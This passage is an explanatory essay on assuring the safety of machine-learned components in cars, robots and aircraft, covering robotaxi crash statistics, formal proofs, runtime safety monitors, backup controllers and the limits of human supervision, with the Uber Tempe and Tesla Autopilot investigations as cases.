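The remaining option is to begin service with a few cars in easy conditions and use each stage as evidence for the next. Kalra and Paddock thought pilot studies might be an essential step, along with regulation designed from the start to change as evidence arrives.

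Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how slowly the stages would have to grow. For a 90% chance of no failure in the next stage, that stage can be only a ninth as long as the whole record so far. An operator that doubles its total hours in the next stage has only even odds of completing it without a failure. The formula's assumption that nothing else is known makes it pessimistic, while its assumption that the software doesn't change makes it optimistic.

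Staged deployment also exposes the public to the car before the evidence is complete. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) defends this by arguing that cars improve faster on the road and that waiting until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from a car that already causes fewer deaths than human drivers, but a weaker reason to deploy one whose death rate is still unknown.

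### What robotaxi fleets now show

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first row of RAND's table. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, to Waymo's counts and treating the human figures as known.

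| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. They are also relevant to Bishop's assumption about severity, because the proportion of injury crashes that are serious did change, though favourably. About 1 in 18 of the injury crashes expected of human drivers is serious, compared with 1 in 61 of Waymo's.

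The human baseline is harder to establish than the sampling error. Waymo takes it from police reports on passenger vehicles, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

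The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars have made these streets safer, but Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a standard. Waymo would also like to compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers, but says nobody knows how many miles sober drivers travel.

#### An independent check

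The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study of Waymo's driverless cars in four cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kinds of crashes that people usually report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on roughly 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

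The cities differed a lot. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco is the best city for injury crashes, with 90% fewer. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the IIHS figure. Even so, a reader's impression of the cars' safety in San Francisco would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

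The data are also limited in coverage. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). IIHS wants better federal monitoring of automated vehicles, and Axios notes that patchy data make it hard to compare crash rates accurately.

#### Why a good average is not enough

None of this shows that Waymo's cars meet any particular safety requirement. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving, roughly a third of what would be needed to show that a single version of the software meets the pedestrian requirement.

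An average can also hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose again that wheelchair users are 1 in 500 of the pedestrians at risk. Human drivers would be expected to injure about 0.2 wheelchair users over the distance Waymo has driven. If a robotaxi were five times as dangerous to wheelchair users as a human driver, the expected number would be about 0.9, and there would still be a 39% chance that none were injured.

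Waymo's results vary widely by type of crash, which an average can hide. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the counts were 9 for Waymo and 13 for human drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Whether a crash happens also depends on the rest of the car and the people around it. If the camera-based detector misses a pedestrian but another sensor finds them, or the pedestrian jumps clear, the detector has failed its requirement but no crash is recorded. Engineers who later change the other sensor would not learn from crash statistics that it had been making up for the detector's misses.

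Waymo makes a similar distinction. Its safety case has to establish before each release that the cars are "safe enough". Waymo says the crash comparison is not meant to establish this, and the crash data serve as a later check on the safety case.

### What mathematicians can prove instead

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test, and such proofs are already possible for some small networks. The best-known example is a set of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 simple units. It receives a few measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and either recommends a turn or reports no conflict.

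In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex uses logic to rule out most of them in large groups. It proved that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input that violated another property, which gave the engineers a specific case to correct. Competitions between verification tools have since used these networks as a benchmark.

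The requirement was easy to write because "straight ahead and approaching" can be defined as a range of angles and speeds. A proof about camera images would have to cover "every image that contains a pedestrian", and nobody can fully define that set.

For images, researchers can prove the narrower property that no sufficiently small change to the pixels will alter the network's answer. The National Academies reported in 2025 that such proofs covered only restricted kinds of change and did not scale to large networks, so engineers had to rely on testing instead. Faster tools could remove the limit on size, but the property would still be too weak, because a detector can satisfy it while missing a wheelchair user in an image and in every slightly altered copy.

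#### Proofs for ordinary software

Proof is becoming more practical for conventional programs. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed at the time. Later, engineers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI models can now write some machine-checked proofs, which reduces this labour. Attempting a proof can also expose bugs, which engineers have to fix before they can complete the proof.

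A proof might show, for example, that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for it. This property is modest, but it has an exact meaning in terms of the program's instructions, so a computer can check every step of the proof.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system to suit it. A carmaker could do this for the ordinary code around its detector, and prove that the code correctly counts the detections in the last ten frames and always commands the brakes after five. The proof would take the detections as given, so the carmaker would still have to test whether the detector reports the pedestrian in five of those frames.

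## Can a conventional safety function protect against a learned component's errors?

A conventional safety function can protect against a learned component's errors if it can detect the danger by itself and bring the system to a safe state in time. In the usual design, the learned component does the task, and engineers put the safety requirement on a simpler function that they can specify and verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of this design as limiting the learned component's authority without having to verify the component.

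Suppose the owner of the reactor installs a learned controller that adjusts the feed to get more product. The trip still stops the feed at 10 bar, whatever raised the pressure. If the learned controller causes one extra overpressure every two years, the overpressure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7 a year, and the trip's highest acceptable PFD falls from 0.005 to about 0.0014. The owner can meet this by testing the trip every three months instead of every year.

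The owner also needs much less evidence about the controller. Six years of operation without an overpressure from the controller would show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than one every two years. Showing by testing alone that it causes no more than one rupture in 100,000 years would take 300,000 years.

The trip still partly depends on the controller, because the trip's 10-second limit is based on the pressure rising by at most 0.1 bar a second. A learned controller might open the feed valve wider than expected and make the pressure rise faster. A mechanical stop on the valve would prevent this. Such a fixed limit works whatever the learned component computes, but only if some range of outputs is always safe. A pedestrian detector has no such range, because even "no pedestrian", which is usually correct, can be fatal when it is wrong.

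### A robot arm that can stop

A factory robot is almost as easy to protect as the reactor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the objective that a robot must not collide with a person. Engineers can check this by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle a laser senses. If people walk at up to 1.6 metres a second and a robot arm takes half a second to stop, the laser scanner must stop the arm when anything comes within 0.8 metres of the space the arm can reach. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, because the arm stops for any obstacle.

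That becomes expensive where automated vehicles deliver goods to the arm all day. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS that stops an arm for people but not for vehicles. The learned component has to tell the two apart, which makes it part of the safety function.

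They tested the learned detector on 2,520 images from their laboratory, which included many difficult cases, and it missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people in them, or 25%. Their limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculate that combining nine consecutive images would be enough, since 0.2518⁹ is about 4 in a million, but only if the misses are independent. One of their examples of a missed person is someone bending down to tie a shoe, who could hold that pose for dozens of images.

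The calculation also compares a probability per group of images with a limit per hour. If ten people approached the arm every hour, the system could fail on at most one approach in a million, which would require 11 independent images.

Kurzidem and colleagues added two further protections. Three ceiling cameras film the arm from different angles, and a conventional program checks for motion. Motion detection should help with a person in a fire-protection suit, whom the learned detector may not recognise, but it may help less with someone crouching still. They left evaluating such measures to the next round of development.

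### Switching to a backup controller

Some systems need to keep moving under control after the learned component loses authority. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that selects which one is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and to update controllers while a system was running. *GURU* (2026) cites uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

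The monitor repeatedly checks whether the safe controller could still prevent an accident if it took over now. Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 2 metres a second, and its safe controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The robot therefore needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the safe controller when the shelf is 1.2 metres away.

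If the engineers can prove only half that braking, perhaps because the floor may be wet, the switch must happen at 2.2 metres. The learned controller then loses another metre of usable floor, even when the floor is dry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by calculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several backup controllers. In tests on path-following for mobile robots, the system stayed safe despite injected faults. The paper also describes an alternative, a safety filter that corrects each unsafe command, but this can make the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

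Fraunhofer IKS built a related "AI Safety Envelope" for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The researchers surrounded the learned planner with several protective measures and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure made the system safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no rates for safety or needless interventions, so readers cannot compare the result with a SIL.

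All these designs need reliable information about where things are. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional monitors are often designed on the assumption that this information is available. If a learned camera system is the warehouse robot's only source of information about the shelf, the monitor will miss the shelf whenever the camera system does.

### The catch rate that counts

A monitor for a pedestrian detector has to catch the conflicts that the detector misses. If the detector misses 1 conflict in 1,000 and the limit for the car is 1 in 100,000, the monitor must catch 99 of every 100 misses:

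*conflicts missed by both = detector's miss rate × share of those misses that the monitor also misses = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001*

A monitor can detect the pedestrian in well over 99% of all conflicts and still fail this requirement. Suppose it detects 99.9% of them. In a million conflicts, the detector and the monitor each miss 1,000 people. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only one person. But somebody in dark clothes on a wet night is hard for both to detect. The requirement allows them to miss at most 10 of the same people. If they miss 100 of the same people, the car misses the pedestrian in 1 conflict in 10,000, which is ten times too many.

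Measuring this catch rate on the road takes as much driving as testing the whole car directly. Showing a 99% catch rate with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch 299 detector misses in a row. The detector misses 1 conflict in 1,000, so collecting that many misses would take about 300,000 conflicts. The carmaker saves effort only if it can establish the catch rate another way, for example by analysing the physics of the monitor's sensor.

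#### When a better driver makes the car less safe

A carmaker might hope to measure the monitor's catch rate once and reuse it as the learned component improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their monitor used conventional software and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and it braked when an obstacle was too close for the car's speed. They saved a learned driver at five stages of training, ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, and replayed the runs to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, two of the versions compared as follows:

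| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. More of its remaining crashes were kinds the monitor could not prevent. The same reversal occurred, less strongly, in the other three traffic conditions. Engineers who reused the second version's catch rate would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39% on average.

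The learned driver was very poor, crashing about every 2 km in this test, so the figures do not apply to real cars. Terrosi and colleagues present them only as proof that the effect can happen. The monitor still made every version safer. But engineers cannot assume in a safety case that the effect is absent, so Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the learned component and the monitor together after every change.

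### Checking what a car sees

The strongest monitors for cars look for obstacles with a separate sensor and a method simple enough to analyse. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a lidar monitor that detects whether something is there without identifying it. Its designers proved that it will detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

*height ≥ k × distance + b*

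The values of *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. The rule also gives a maximum safe speed. Suppose the proof covers detecting a small child at up to 15 metres. With the reaction time and braking from the parked-car example, the car can stop within that distance from 43 km/h. If it only had to detect adults, and could do so at 30 metres, it could travel at up to 66 km/h.

In the CARLA simulator, researchers made a learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the older version of the monitor still braked, and the car got stuck. The new version uses the learned driver's own lane detection to judge whether the obstacle is in the way. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the monitor releases the accelerator but does not brake.

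Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor to rely on the component it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor for a learned obstacle detector may use lane detection if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, but may not use any output that the detector depends on, because a single error could then make both fail. They accept a small loss of robustness to reduce needless stops.

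The guarantee assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary. It also holds for vehicles moving away, as on a motorway, but not for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

#### Rules for the detector's output

A monitor can also check the detector's output for signs of error. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a framework that turns a precisely worded rule into a small monitoring program. Yang and Wang's rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. They tested it in CARLA with a widely used object detector, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

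The detector violated the rule's intent in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of those 29, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 images. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and detected the disappearance.

Catching 29 of 31 failures is a rate of 93.5%. That would reduce a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15,500, which is still more than six times the limit. With only 31 failures, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

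In both failures the monitor missed, the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. That rule is useful in a simulator, which records what each object is, but on the road the monitor would need another way to detect that the supposed statue is a person. The original rule also does not protect a pedestrian the detector never reports.

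Yang and Wang suggest developing such a monitor to ASIL B to protect an ASIL D function, but ASIL decomposition would then require the learned component to meet ASIL B too.

### Two channels that work differently

The designers could instead give the car two complete detectors, either of which can apply the brakes. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) compares this two-channel arrangement with a single channel plus a tester that can shut the channel down. The tester leaves a weak point at the single channel's input, which a second full channel removes. But identical channels would share systematic errors, as the Boeing 787's control units did, so designers use different technologies and sometimes different developers for each channel. *GURU* reports that operating experience with digital controls in nuclear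 plants also points to the danger of shared errors and to diverse design as the defence.

The beta factor used for the reactor's trip can also be used to estimate how different the two detectors have to be. If each misses 1 conflict in 1,000 and 5% of those misses are shared, the car misses about 1 in 20,000. To get close to 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of the misses can be shared. That is the lowest value on the checklist that Lundteigen adapted for hardware, and nobody has an equivalent checklist for two neural networks.

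Cameras and lidars have different weaknesses. For example, darkness impairs a camera much more than a lidar. The transformer design by Kirchner and colleagues relies on this difference, but their proposed implementation converts the lidar data into an image, aligns it with the camera's image and passes both through the same network. A flaw in that network could affect both. The design is a concept, and they report no tests of it.

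### Unfamiliar inputs and conditions

Engineers can also try to detect when the learned component faces conditions it can't handle. For example, a car approved only for motorways in daylight and good weather could determine its position by satellite and use a camera to check for darkness, fog or rain. It would drive itself only when the approved conditions were met. The satellite check is conventional, but the National Academies warn that if the weather check depends on a learned component, that component's errors can also threaten safety.

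Novelty detectors look for unfamiliar inputs within the approved conditions, such as a dog when the training categories included no animals. Ferreira and colleagues survey several methods:

- A second network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and a badly rebuilt image counts as unfamiliar.
- The monitor compares activity inside the detector with patterns recorded during training.
- The detector runs several times with different parts switched off, and disagreement between its answers indicates uncertainty.
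- The monitor uses the detector's own confidence score, although neural networks are often confident when they are wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues report that results for these methods conflict, and that several did well in the papers that introduced them but poorly in an independent comparison. They also argue that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors.

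Suppose 1% of conflicts look unfamiliar, and the pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of these and 0.05% of the rest. Overall, it misses about 1 in 1,000. A perfect novelty detector would catch every miss in the unfamiliar conflicts, but those are only about half of all misses, so the car would still miss about 1 pedestrian in 2,000. In 95% of the unfamiliar conflicts, the pedestrian detector would have found the pedestrian without help.

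Novelty detectors are also hard to test. Once developers have collected examples of something new, they usually want to train on them, after which the examples are no longer new. They can hold some back to estimate an error rate, but the National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether these examples resemble the new situations the car will encounter.

### The cost of needless stops

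A more sensitive monitor catches more errors but also intervenes more often when nothing is wrong. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise weighs unnecessary interventions against the gain in safety.

For a car, the harm from a monitor's false alarms can easily exceed the benefit. At ten images a second, a monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm in 1 check in 100,000, the car brakes needlessly about every three hours. Pedestrian conflicts arise once in 100 hours and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of them, so the monitor is needed only once in 100,000 hours. The car would brake needlessly 36,000 times for every useful intervention. If 1 needless stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end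 collision, the monitor would cause 36 collisions for each pedestrian conflict in which it was needed.

The monitor could raise only one false alarm in 360 million checks if it were to brake needlessly no more than once in 10,000 hours. FAME's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenarios.

Waiting for several detections in a row reduces false alarms, but at 50 km/h each additional image adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Designers can also limit when the monitor acts. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that an obstacle detector's errors are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances, so the monitor could act only under those conditions.

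### When stopping is not safe

A needless stop in a factory loses some production, but in other settings a stop can be dangerous. Klüver and colleagues note that halting all movement is usually a safe state for an industrial machine but may not be for an aircraft in flight, a moving car or a heart pacemaker.

By the same braking figures, a car at 130 km/h needs about 100 metres to stop, so its monitor must reliably detect obstacles that far away. A car that stops in a motorway lane also becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it.

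Yang and Wang distinguish three responses to an alarm. The system can stop, switch to a backup that keeps it running, or continue more cautiously. For a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend the cautious response of slowing down and moving closer, which may let the vision system recognise the object. The car can do this without determining whether the detector is wrong, and slowing down unnecessarily is less dangerous than an emergency stop.

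An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so it needs a backup controller. If the monitor and the backup can use conventional measurements of speed, height and attitude, engineers can verify both without any learned perception. A learned system that lands by recognising the runway in a camera image is harder to replace, because its backup needs another way to find the runway, such as a radio beam. Similarly, for a car to leave the motorway safely, its backup must find the hard shoulder and check that it is empty.

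## Can a person be relied on to catch a learned component's errors?

A person can often help a learned component that reports a difficulty and can wait for an answer, but probably won't catch enough of its sudden, unreported errors. Driver-assistance systems depend on people to catch those errors. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong.

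To catch an error, the driver has to notice it without a warning, work out what to do, and act in time. Suppose that, as in the detector's requirement, a car travelling at 50 km/h may start to respond when a pedestrian is only 19 metres away. If the car does not brake, a driver who waits until that point and then takes a second to press the pedal needs 26 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. To be sure of stopping, the driver must brake before finding out whether the car would have, and doing this for every pedestrian would mean doing the braking that the system was meant to do.

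Like a technical monitor, the driver must also catch 99 of every 100 misses. HSE expects no better than that even from a plant operator who has minutes to answer an alarm.

### Why better automation is harder to supervise

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. In a process plant, the remaining work is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

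People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is difficult because the operator is out of practice and lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to prepare this way, and handling the emergency probably takes more skill than ordinary operation.

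Bainbridge also describes the "impossible task" of supervising a computer that makes a decision because human judgement is inadequate. The supervisor has no good basis for rejecting the computer's answer. This applies more to a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis than to a driver, who can usually recognise a pedestrian.

More reliable automation makes these problems worse, because the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to expect an error. If a conflict occurs once every 100 hours and the detector misses 1 in 1,000, a driver who uses the system for an hour a day would encounter a miss about once in 274 years. A better detector can therefore make the car less safe. Suppose an older detector misses 1 conflict in 100 and its wary driver catches 99% of the misses, so together they miss 1 in 10,000. If a new detector misses only 1 in 1,000 but its relaxed driver catches only 80% of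 the misses, together they miss 1 in 5,000, which is twice the older rate.

Those figures are illustrative, and Bainbridge gives no catch rates. But the paper's advice for very fast failures does not depend on them. Designers should provide a reliable automatic response, and if they cannot, they should not build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

### What happens in experiments

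Many studies of automated driving measure how long people take to resume control after a signal. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In the slowest case, the car would have travelled about 800 metres.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, and less in urgent situations. A designer cannot use that average as the warning time because many drivers would need longer.

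An error is harder to catch when the system doesn't signal it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The researchers told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a bag, and 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

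With 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be from about 18% to 39%. Even the lowest figure is far above the 1% that the pedestrian requirement allows. The drivers saw the object but did not realise in time that they had to act, and an eye-tracking camera could not have detected this.

#### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors reading a case have more time than drivers, but wrong advice can still mislead them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

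The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference, or 23 percentage points. All the doctors had already taken an AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. The trial was small and used written cases, so it gives a poor estimate of how often doctors miss such errors in hospitals.

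Experience helps people catch a learned component's errors, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 80% and 20% correctly.

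### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat to catch the software's errors. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
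| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The design therefore relied on the operator when the danger was greatest, but the system did not notify her of this.

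An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

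It also found that Uber had done little to prevent this. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The operator had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

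Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as a notable failure of safety requirements. This is compatible with the NTSB's finding about the operator, because Uber's safety argument required an attentive operator and Uber had the means to check whether the operator was paying attention.

Uber later returned to two operators, removed the braking suppression and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds, which made operators more likely to be watching. It also changed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere, which made the car less dependent on its operator. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian.

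### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit something in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of the 211 were fatal.

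NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Carrier Management (2022) quotes NHTSA as saying that in an earlier group of crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

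The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its steering function when drivers tried to adjust the car's steering. NHTSA thought this could discourage them from taking part in the driving. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed.

These figures show that many of the failures were not caused by a lack of time. They do not give a catch rate, because they omit drivers who intervened successfully.

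#### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy increased monitoring just after drivers switched the system on, made some warnings larger, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or nearly 99%, had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

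Installing a recall remedy does not prove that it works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) listed 20 crashes in Tesla cars that already had the remedy. When testers covered the cabin camera, the warnings began no differently before and after the recall. The crash count alone does not show that the remedy failed, because the number of crashes per mile may still have fallen, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage.

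Later investigations have focused on Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, over concern that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) also reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026.

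The system's role in a crash is often hard to establish. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), but Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputed this (Felber, *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described three more deadly crashes from federal filings, but redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn.

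### Requirements for the machine

Designers cannot build an attentive driver, but they can specify how a car responds to an inattentive one. Each common remedy can become a requirement that engineers can test. The figures here are illustrative:

| What designers want from people | What they can require from the machine |
|---|---|
| Watch the road | Warn a driver who looks away for 2 seconds at a time, or for 10 of the last 30 seconds |
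| Use the system only where it works | Refuse to engage on roads with crossing traffic |
| Be ready to take over | Warn 10 seconds before a planned handover, and stop safely if nobody responds |
| Know the system's limits | Stay locked until the driver passes a simulator test with unannounced errors |
| Give good remote advice | Wait safely for the answer, and reject it if the sensors show an obstacle |

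#### Driver monitoring

The details of a monitoring requirement matter. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Ford's monitoring system restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, however briefly.

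If such a timer allows 5 seconds, a driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second would never receive a warning, despite looking away 90% of the time. The 10-in-30 rule alone would warn this driver after 11 seconds.

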